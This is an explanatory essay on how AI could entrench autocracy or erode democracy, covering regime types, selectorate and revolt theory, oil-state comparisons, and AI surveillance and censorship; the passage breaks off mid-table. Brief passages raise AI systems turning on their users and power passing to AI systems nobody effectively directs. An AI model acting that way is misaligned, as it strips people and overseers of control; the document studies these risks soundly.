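# AI-Enabled Autocracy, Democratic Resilience and the World's Dependence on the United States

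## Democracy, autocracy and the country that leads in AI

AI-enabled autocracy is autocratic rule established or maintained largely through artificial intelligence. No government today fully fits that description, though several use AI to watch and censor their citizens. Rulers have long needed people to carry weapons, staff ministries, do the work and pay taxes, and all of these people can refuse. The concern is that if AI systems could do enough of that work, refusal would constrain rulers less.

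American companies build the strongest AI systems, so other democracies increasingly depend on the United States for this technology, and on the United States staying democratic.

### Kinds of regime, and how countries move between them

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. A widely used classification comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden for which several thousand experts score countries on hundreds of attributes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide countries into two kinds of autocracy and two kinds of democracy. A closed autocracy, such as China, holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are unfair because speech and association are too restricted or the voting is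 not honest enough. An electoral democracy, such as Brazil, has free and fair elections, with universal suffrage and reasonable freedom for parties, media and civil society. A liberal democracy, such as Denmark, also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protected civil liberties and equality before the law.

Hungary was the best-known electoral autocracy in Europe, and its 2026 election showed that a ruler can tilt an election and still lose it. Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years, most of them with a two-thirds majority in parliament that let his party pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral system and reshape the courts. Nord and colleagues still classed the country as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats, as WSOC-TV's *Following an election earthquake, Hungary ponders life after Orbán* reported,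 and Orbán conceded within three hours of the polls closing, according to Prospect's *The fight for Hungarian democracy is only just beginning* (2026). His defeat did not remove his appointees at the Constitutional Court, the prosecutor's office and the media authority, whose terms ran for years. Carothers (2026) judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that by September the new government was rebuilding democracy energetically, with some stumbles.

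Autocratization is a sustained decline in a country's democratic qualities, whether or not it ends in autocracy. To separate such declines from noise, *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) sets thresholds on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. The United States is now in such an episode. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over fifty years that it has not been classed as liberal. The classification is borderline because the margin of error extends into the liberal category. Congress's ability to constrain the president declined most, while elections changed little.

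Democracies commonly decline through executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes checks on their own power step by step, often by legal means. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) contrasts this with a coup, which illegally ousts a sitting government. Its leading example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional changes that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over appointments to the council that oversees judges and over the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Because each change was made by a vote or an elected official's decree, Erdoğan could present it as the will of the people, and opponents had no single moment to raise the alarm. The Carnegie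 Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees clear signs of the same process in Donald Trump's second presidency.

Democratic resilience is a democracy's ability to avoid autocratization, or to stop and reverse it before democracy breaks down. Boese and colleagues treat these as two separate stages, because a country can fail at the first and succeed at the second. Switzerland has avoided autocratization, while South Korea began to autocratize in 2008 and came out of the episode in 2016 still a democracy. In a January 2025 policy brief, the V-Dem Institute also counts recovery after a breakdown, as in Zambia, and calls it "bounce back" resilience. Hungary's democracy had already failed by the narrower definition, but it may yet prove resilient by the wider one. The choice of definition matters for AI because, if AI makes autocracy harder to end, a country can no longer count on recovering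 after a breakdown and is left with only the narrower kind of resilience.

A good record is no guarantee at either stage. Mali had held elections for two decades and was considered one of Africa's model democracies when its army seized power in March 2012.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies train and run these systems on compute, meaning chips and data centres, so whoever controls more compute can run more copies at once. An AI agent is a system that works through a task of many steps with little supervision. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google,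 also American, is the only other company at the frontier. The closest foreign competitors are Chinese, and no other democracy has a company at that level.

AI agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes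 both fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

Companies' own records support this. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users to 79% for monitoring the training of a model.

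Models do less well at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A ruler who hoped to replace people with AI would soon run into this unevenness. Checking tax returns or sorting intercepted messages resembles work that agents already do well, but deciding whether a general is loyal or how much a province will tolerate does not. Given the pace of progress over the past year, nobody knows how long that gap will last.

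### An argument in four steps

The case for connecting AI, autocracy and the United States runs as follows.

1. AI may reduce rulers' need for people.
2. This may make autocracy easier to establish and harder to end.
3. Democracies differ in how well they resist.
4. If one democracy holds most of the power, its failure harms all the others.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

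80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to spend their careers on, ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing. In *Extreme power concentration*, it points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs a project that size has to persuade the workforce that the aim is good, or at least acceptable, whereas an AI workforce would not need persuading. Even a selfish government also has a reason to look after its citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

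This step is a forecast. One could check it over time by measuring how much police, military and administrative work AI does, and what share of public revenue still comes from wages. The forecast will be wrong if AI's abilities level off below what governing requires. It will also be wrong, or at least premature, if rulers do not trust the systems. 80,000 Hours grants that anyone who fears an AI might turn on its user has less reason to attempt a takeover with one.

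The argument that autocracy grows stronger when it needs fewer people rests on two claims, one about seizing power and the other about holding it. A plotter today needs accomplices, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but a small group that controlled enough military AI might need hardly any accomplices. Strikes and uprisings work against a regime in power because it needs the strikers' labour or fears the crowd's strength, and a fully automated economy and army would remove that need and that fear. Death has also limited how long any dictator could rule, but a government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims.

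Neither claim follows automatically from the first step. A government that needed few workers and soldiers could still answer to courts and voters if control of the law and the AI systems remained in many hands. A January 2026 overview by the Carnegie Endowment finds that AI threatens elections and public debate but can also improve representation, citizen participation and the running of government. Hungary is evidence that a ruler can capture most of a country's institutions and still lose power in one election. It is weaker evidence about AI-enabled autocracy, because Orbán's system relied on human officials, including to count the votes.

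Boese and colleagues compared democracies from 1900 to 2019 and found that strong courts and long experience of democracy were associated both with avoiding a decline and with escaping breakdown once a decline had begun. Wealth was associated only with avoiding a decline. Roughly one in five democracies that began to decline escaped breakdown. These findings are correlations, and they come entirely from a period when every judge, officer and tax collector was a human being who could refuse an order. There is good evidence, then, that democracies differ in resilience, but it is an open question whether the same protections would hold against a ruler who needs fewer people.

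The last step concerns the United States as a democratic hegemon, a democracy so much stronger than the others that their security and access to technology depend on it. This step doesn't rely on the first two. If an American president dismantled the checks on the office without help from AI, as happened in Turkey, allied governments whose armies, hospitals and tax offices ran on American AI would still be exposed, because an unaccountable government could cut off access or set political conditions for it. How much harm this did would depend on how easily the allies could find a substitute. If good AI became cheap and widely available, the failure of American democracy would harm them less, which is one reason 80,000 Hours includes data centres in democracies outside the United States among its proposed remedies.

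One argument for concentration, however, is that a developer with no competitors would face less pressure to compromise on safety. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a real consideration, but replies that regulation, international coordination and technical work could manage the same dangers without putting one actor in charge, and that a contest to become the sole leader might push competitors to take greater risks.

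### Three outcomes

"AI-enabled autocracy" can refer to three quite different futures.

In one scenario, existing autocracies become more secure. For example, the Chinese Communist Party might use AI to protect its rule from protest, disloyal officials and internal rivals. This could happen without any democracy failing and without the autocracy leading in AI, because systems somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough to monitor a population. The crucial question is whether AI makes autocracy harder to end.

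In another scenario, a democracy turns autocratic. The most important factors are the democracy's resilience and whether AI reduces the number of people whose help an aspiring autocrat needs. The country could be small, and its neighbours could remain free, shelter its exiles and pressure its government.

In the last, one autocratic state dominates the world. An existing autocracy could reach that position by gaining a decisive lead in AI, or the leading democracy could turn autocratic and keep its lead. According to 80,000 Hours, AI that improves AI could give one country a temporary monopoly, and if that country's economy then grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, the country would end up richer than the rest of the world combined. The organisation calls this speculative. Unlike other autocracies, such a regime would face no outside threat, so foreign pressure or defeat in war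 could no longer bring it down.

The evidence is much stronger for growing repression in autocracies and the decline of established democracies than for world domination by one state. Nord and colleagues already record the first two, and neither trend needed advanced AI. World domination by one state has no precedent, and even the most powerful government today does not make all the important decisions. Policies also affect the three risks differently. Keeping the best chips and models inside the United States might make Chinese domination less likely, but it does nothing to protect American democracy, and it leaves US allies with fewer alternatives if that democracy fails.

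## Why rulers need their people, and how AI could change that

Rulers share money and power because they risk losing office if they don't. Selectorate theory applies this to the supporters a ruler relies on directly. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply it to everyone else, who can threaten to revolt. AI could weaken both groups' leverage over rulers, though not necessarily at the same time.

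### The supporters a ruler must keep

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some chance of becoming important to the ruler. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but Hussein depended only on the Republican Guard and his kinsmen. The four authors developed the theory at length in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

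A ruler can spend on private goods, such as cash, contracts and protection from the law, which go only to the coalition. The ruler can also spend on public goods, such as courts, schools and public health, which benefit everyone. If the whole budget goes on private goods, each supporter gets the budget divided by W, the number of people in the coalition.

Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend, a selectorate of 10 million, and a coalition of 100,000 officers, officials and party organisers. AI then takes over so much of their work that the ruler needs only 1,000 of them.

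| | W = 100,000 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible reward per supporter (budget ÷ W) | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Cost to each supporter of $1 billion in public spending | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of a place under the next ruler (W ÷ S) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected reward for defecting (budget ÷ S) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The remaining supporters have much more reason to oppose public spending. If spending $1 billion on courts and hospitals is worth $15,000 to each supporter, members of the larger coalition gain from it because each gives up only $10,000. In the smaller coalition, each member gives up $1 million for the same benefit. A ruler who built the hospitals anyway would risk losing supporters to a rival who promised them the money. The rest of the population still needs the hospitals, but the ruler can stay in power without their support.

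Loyalty also becomes cheaper relative to the budget as the coalition shrinks. Supporters who bring down a ruler cannot be sure of a place in the next ruler's coalition, because the new ruler can choose from the whole selectorate. Multiplying the reward (budget ÷ W) by the chance of getting it (W ÷ S) gives an expected $1,000 a year for defecting, whatever the size of the coalition. The ruler only has to pay each supporter slightly more than that. In this simple version, slightly more than $1 million a year would keep all 1,000 supporters loyal, compared with $100 million for the original coalition, and the ruler could keep the difference. Real plotters promise one another places in advance, which raises the price of loyalty.

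This result depends on a pool of 10 million possible replacements. If only 10,000 people had the skills and access to run the AI systems, a supporter would have a one in ten chance of a place under the next ruler, and the expected reward for defecting would rise to $1 million. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues associate a small coalition and a small selectorate with monarchies and military juntas, where loyalty is weaker. Automation could therefore leave a ruler dependent on a few technicians who are hard to replace.

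The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Most countries with large coalitions are democracies, so the effects of coalition size and democracy are difficult to separate. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the 2003 book credited their shared effects to coalition size alone. After correction, 28 of the book's 70 results for coalition size lost statistical significance and another five reversed direction. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) has since introduced a new measure of coalition size built from V-Dem's data. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the more basic problem that many autocracies have no working rules for choosing a successor, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition.

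Regimes with larger and more varied support have also tended to last longer, including among autocracies, according to *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026), which reviews data on regimes since 1789. An average regime that relied on one social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down within a year, compared with less than 4% for one that relied on ten or more. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but not of military coups. This suggests that a ruler who used AI to rely on fewer supporters would face a higher risk of revolt, unless AI could also help prevent or suppress revolts.

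### The threat of revolt

According to Smith (2022), who helped develop selectorate theory, rulers widen their coalition when they fear a revolt more than a coup, which leads towards democracy, and narrow it when they fear a coup more. If AI protected rulers from revolts but not from coups by insiders, the theory would predict narrower coalitions.

Fear of revolt can produce democracy. Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although it could expect new voters to demand higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did so because it feared revolt and people would not have believed a promise to share its wealth unless they could vote.

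In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolt is usually too costly to attempt, but conditions sometimes change and make it worthwhile, even though it would destroy part of the economy. The elite can then hand over money or extend the vote. Money alone may not be enough, because the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. Extending the vote solves this problem by letting the majority set taxes from then on.

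The outcome depends on q, the probability that a revolt is worthwhile in any given year. If q is above a threshold, the poor can expect frequent payments, and the elite can buy peace without giving up power. Below that threshold, the elite has to extend the vote when a crisis comes. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

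If AI made a successful revolt impossible, q would fall to zero. The elite in the model would then never face a crisis, and would share neither money nor votes. This applies most directly to countries that are not yet democracies, because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this assumption on the grounds that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. The model cannot show whether they would still be hard to exclude if they could no longer revolt.

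The British figures fit the theory. Inequality rose until about 1871 and then fell, while taxes grew from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The timing of reforms elsewhere also fits. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. But elites may also have changed their values or competed with one another for new voters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these factors probably contributed, especially to women's suffrage.

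*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a recent review of this literature, gives revolt a smaller role. It finds little correlation between how heavily armed a population is and how democratic its country is, and concludes that fear of the people was probably not the main cause of democratisation. This is a weak test, because people can threaten rulers without weapons, for example through a general strike. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or helped along, which leaves out many of the cases where revolt mattered most.

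Von Knebel puts more weight on three other conditions. When growth reduced inequality, the rich had less to fear from democracy, because poorer voters had less reason to demand heavy redistribution. Governments that needed mass armies had a reason to offer the vote in return for military service, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Large-scale automation could undermine all three conditions. Von Knebel judges that the greatest threats to democracy are rising inequality and the loss of workers' bargaining power, with automated armies and cheaper repression also contributing.

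The review also discusses why democracies, once established, did well against autocracies. One study it cites found that national income per person rose by about 20% after a country democratised, though studies disagree about whether democracies innovate more. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. A third advantage is that they handle information better than central planners, who in the Soviet Union could not process enough of it to run an economy. Von Knebel considers this the advantage most likely to disappear, because AI could process huge amounts of information centrally. According to the review, all of this rests on a short history with few cases.

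### What AI would have to replace

**Labour.** Before a ruler could do without workers, AI would have to do nearly all office work, and robots would have to farm, build, repair and care for people. AI agents still fall short on office work that needs judgment, and robots are further behind on physical work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through earlier waves of automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI might learn the new tasks too. Until then, partial automation could even give some workers more bargaining power. For example, a strike by the few hundred electricians who kept a country's data centres running might do more damage than a strike by 100,000 clerks.

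**Taxes.** For a ruler to stop depending on people's taxes, AI companies would have to earn enough to fund the state, and the government would have to be able to tax them. This could happen only after AI had replaced much of the labour that people now pay tax on. It also depends on where the profits go. A government outside the United States could lose income tax from its own workers without gaining much from the American companies that replaced them, which would leave it poorer and still dependent on its taxpayers.

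**Soldiers and police.** According to Kulveit and colleagues, human forces constrain a government because they can refuse orders and because they have families and friends among the people they police. A government that mistreats the population therefore risks losing the support of its forces. It could escape both constraints only if machines could patrol streets, search buildings, guard prisoners, hold territory, and supply and repair themselves. Drones already do some surveillance and killing, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for soldiers well before they replace them entirely. Breaking up an unarmed crowd may be much easier for machines than winning a war, so a ruler could become safe from protest while still needing human soldiers to fight foreign enemies. But rebels could also get cheap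 autonomous weapons, which would make revolt a greater threat.

**Officials.** To replace officials, AI would have to assess taxes, decide applications, keep records and draft rules. This is the closest of the four to being feasible, because most of the work involves text and data. Officials matter politically because they can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or leak it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a ruler can control AI systems, those systems don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. But a ruler who can't check what the systems are doing would still have an unreliable bureaucracy. Senior officials would be harder to replace than junior ones, because more of their work depends on judgment.

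People who refuse to cooperate with a ruler can stop the government from functioning only if they are numerous enough or hard enough to replace, so a ruler would not need to replace everyone. AI systems that obey one leader would make it easier to govern without those who refuse, and so would better surveillance, which can identify the organisers of a strike before it starts.

### Losing influence without a coup

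All this might happen without any ruler planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. They think this dependence on human work may be the more important reason, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Competition would then gradually take decisions away from people. Companies and countries that kept people in charge of every decision would fall behind rivals that let AI decide faster. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to lobby against rules that protected human jobs, and governments funded by those profits would have less reason to resist. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. People might end up rich but with little influence or, at worst,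 unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems would use these more profitably.

This differs from AI-enabled autocracy because power could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively directs, rather than to an autocrat. But the two could easily overlap, since people who had already lost their economic leverage would find it harder to resist someone who wanted to take power.

The argument is theoretical, and its weakest point is the claim that dependence makes rulers serve their people. Stalin needed the labour of tens of millions of peasants and workers, yet he starved and imprisoned millions of them. Dependence may only stop a ruler from destroying the whole workforce, since the state couldn't survive without it. If so, courts, parties and elections account for much of the difference between a tolerable government and a terrible one, and automation threatens people mainly by making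 those institutions easier to remove.

### Oil states as a test

Some governments already need less from their people. A rentier state gets its income largely from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. It can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay its army well, all of which reduce the pressure for democracy. If AI profits came to fund governments in the same way, the effects might resemble those in oil states.

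Researchers dispute whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that oil wealth prevented democracy. Most of the 53 resource-rich countries they examined became more democratic over time.

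Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from the developing world's oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. The oil states had become slightly more democratic, but by much less than other countries. Ranjit Lall later reanalysed the data, correcting for missing values, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

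Further evidence comes from countries whose oil ran down. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 producers and found that 33 were more democratic ten years after production peaked. After 15 years, their scores on V-Dem's electoral democracy index had risen by an average of 0.09 relative to the trend among producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and both pro-democracy protests and electoral competition increased. Something else that happened at the same time in each country could have caused these changes, but that is less likely because the scores had been flat before the peak and the peaks came in different years.

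The dispute shows that who owns the income matters. Oil did little to protect autocrats while foreign companies took the profits. A country whose citizens paid American companies for AI would resemble an oil state before nationalisation. The countries most likely to become rentier states through AI are therefore those with large AI companies that their governments can tax or seize, which today means the United States and China.

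Norway shows that oil money need not destroy a democracy. Before production began, Norwegian law made the oil and gas common property. According to the economics site VoxEU, the state has since taken about 80% of the profits above normal returns and saved most of the money in a public fund. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its people continued to work, pay tax and serve in the army. Andersen and Ross's results also concern autocracies that failed to become democratic, rather than democracies that broke down. The oil comparison is therefore stronger evidence that AI could make autocracy harder to end than that it could make democracies fail.

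The analogy with oil is imperfect. Oil pays for soldiers and officials, but AI could do their jobs, so it could free a ruler from depending on more people than oil ever has. But AI is also easier to move than an oil field, because a company can avoid a tax by building its next data centre in another country. Von Knebel notes that mobile wealth has tended to favour democracy, because it limits how much any government can take.

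### How citizens could keep their power

Citizens might own part of the AI economy, either through a public fund like Norway's or by holding shares themselves. They could then have an income without wages, and the government would still have to tax them to get their money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people well off, but they expect people's influence to shrink if AI systems make most of the decisions.

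A government that promises everyone an AI dividend may stop paying once nobody can make it continue. Acemoglu and Robinson identified this problem, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded them and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, describes it as an obstacle to economic reform, because people don't believe a ruler who would later gain by breaking a promise. Norway dealt with it by settling ownership in law before the oil money arrived, under a government that voters could remove. Shares that courts protect are harder to take away than a payment that a minister can cancel, but they stay safe only while the courts can enforce the owners' rights.

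Votes might also continue to influence governments even if citizens lost their economic leverage. Pensioners can't go on strike, and many pay little tax, yet parties in most democracies compete hard for their support. Clarke and Stone's results offer some indirect support for this view, because much of the apparent effect of coalition size turned out to be due to democracy and national income. AI could even give citizens more of a say, for instance by helping governments consider far more public comments. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) discusses this possibility along with the danger of an inflexible automated bureaucracy. But a vote removes a government only if officials count it honestly and soldiers and police accept the result. Pensioners can rely on human officials and soldiers for this, while citizens of a largely automated state would have to rely on whoever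 controlled the machines.

Finally, automation may be slow or incomplete. That would give countries time to spread ownership and write new rules, and many people would keep their leverage in the meantime. The order of automation would matter as much as its speed. If AI replaced office workers first, a ruler would face a large unemployed population and have to rely on soldiers who were their relatives. If it replaced soldiers and police first, the ruler could put down protests but would still need people to work and pay tax. Replacing soldiers and police first is more dangerous for democracy, and it doesn't require AI to transform the economy.

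## AI as a tool of surveillance, censorship and propaganda

Even without robot soldiers, a ruler can reduce the risk of revolt by finding the people who would organise it. The state has to collect data about its population, work out who did what, predict who will cause trouble next, and send someone to stop them. It can also try to shape what everyone else believes, so that fewer people want to revolt.

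Most of the measured effects of AI on surveillance and censorship come from narrow tools, which do one job, such as matching a face to a photograph or scoring a post for political sensitivity. The recent experiments on persuasion used general systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read, write and argue about almost anything.

### Collecting data and recognising people

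States kept files on their citizens long before AI, but people had to read them. *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), argues that AI gives security forces scale, speed and efficiency because it can sort messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people. As the cost of running advanced models falls, poorer governments can afford to use them too.

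Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to monitor the Uyghur minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data with utility records and a database of second-hand cars. Much of its power comes from joining these records, but joining databases also spreads their mistakes. American police databases, for example, are often out of date or wrong, so a licence-plate camera that relies on them can send officers after the wrong driver.

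Face recognition lets the state identify people after the event. Moscow's metro introduced the Sfera system to let passengers pay with their faces, and by 2022 police had detained 141 people whom the system had identified as protesters. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in Astrakhan whom the authorities identified from surveillance footage and who received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. An officer with enough time could identify one man from a recording, but software makes it practical to pursue thousands of such minor acts.

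*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known attempt to measure whether AI surveillance works. They compared news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of nearly three million government purchases. After unrest, local governments bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

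To test whether the technology then reduced protest, the economists used changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than in places that had not. The suppliers also benefited, producing about 50% more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

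This is good evidence that officials respond to unrest by buying surveillance technology, but weaker evidence that the technology prevents protest. Places that bought more of it may have changed their policing in other ways, and censorship may have kept some protests out of the news. The data also predate today's language models. In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest.

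The China Dissent Monitor has since recorded a continuing rise in public dissent in China despite growing surveillance, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. This doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because cameras could deter some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures provoked others. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police stations. Other governments can now buy some of the same capability ready-made, but they still have to find people to act on what the cameras record.

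### Predicting dissent

It is harder to predict who will protest than to recognise someone who already has. A prediction system gives each person or message a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more people who were no threat, which can provoke a backlash, while a high one lets more opponents escape notice. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

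The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning protests, and the police can choose between two settings.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 900 | 500 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 500 |
| Share of other residents flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Other residents flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
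| Organisers among those flagged | fewer than 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China alternates between the two. Local officials, whose superiors judge them on stability, apply controls broadly. When this causes a backlash, Beijing loosens the controls and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Their main example is the zero-covid policy, which the government relaxed in December 2022 after nationwide protests. The example fits their argument only loosely, because people were protesting against lockdowns as a whole and the policy was also straining the economy.

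No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, but a better system could reduce both. If it caught the same 900 organisers and flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, the police would have about 1,000 mistaken cases, few enough to check by hand. General AI systems might come closer to this accuracy because they can interpret a whole conversation, while older tools might look for particular words. But threats would still be rare, and people would still change their behaviour to avoid detection.

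A state may also accept the errors. Sania and colleagues report that IJOP treated changes in facial expression as signs of criminality, and that detentions were based on simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions. These crude methods still enabled mass detention. Uyghurs are a small minority and could do little to punish the government for its mistakes, whereas the lockdowns angered people across the country. The calibration dilemma may therefore protect a majority much better than a minority.

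### Censorship and the problem of hidden views

Censorship also depends on prediction, because software has to identify which posts are politically sensitive. In a March 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos and automatically block sensitive posts. Automatic blocking lets a platform suppress material before it spreads.

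But the software learns from what people post, and people who fear punishment hide their views. Repression therefore leaves the software with fewer examples of honest criticism and makes it worse at recognising it. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". When a crisis prompts people to say what they really think, they may use language the software has rarely seen.

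Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains how Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, using a Chinese company's model for scoring political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further during crises. According to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), more data did not easily solve the problem.

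However, data from freer countries can improve AI used for repression elsewhere, as *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023) points out. Today's language models have read large amounts of uncensored text, including criticism of autocratic governments, so they may recognise criticism that a model trained on censored posts would miss. Yang's experiment can't settle whether they do, because it tested a narrow tool. Even a model that read text perfectly could not discover the views of people who never express them.

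### Acting on a warning

Surveillance stops a protest only if someone acts on the information it gathers. Lian's later Journal of Democracy essay, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), argues that autocrats still depend on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey.

Autocrats can also use AI to monitor the officials who carry out their orders. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The technology apparently worked, but the state still needed the cooperation of the officials the system exposed.

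In other cases, people remain in charge but stop making real decisions. Israel's army has used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The army says that analysts check each target against international law and its own rules. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10%. If officers come to trust such recommendations, someone who would refuse to draw up a list of people to arrest might still approve one produced by a computer. A ruler could then weaken human judgment without replacing the officers.

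### Similar tools in democracies

Lavender is one of six systems that Sania and colleagues compared across ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They drew on official documents, technical audits, leaked material and investigative reporting.

| System | Where and how it is used | Problem identified |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | US: a private network of licence-plate cameras that police can search | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
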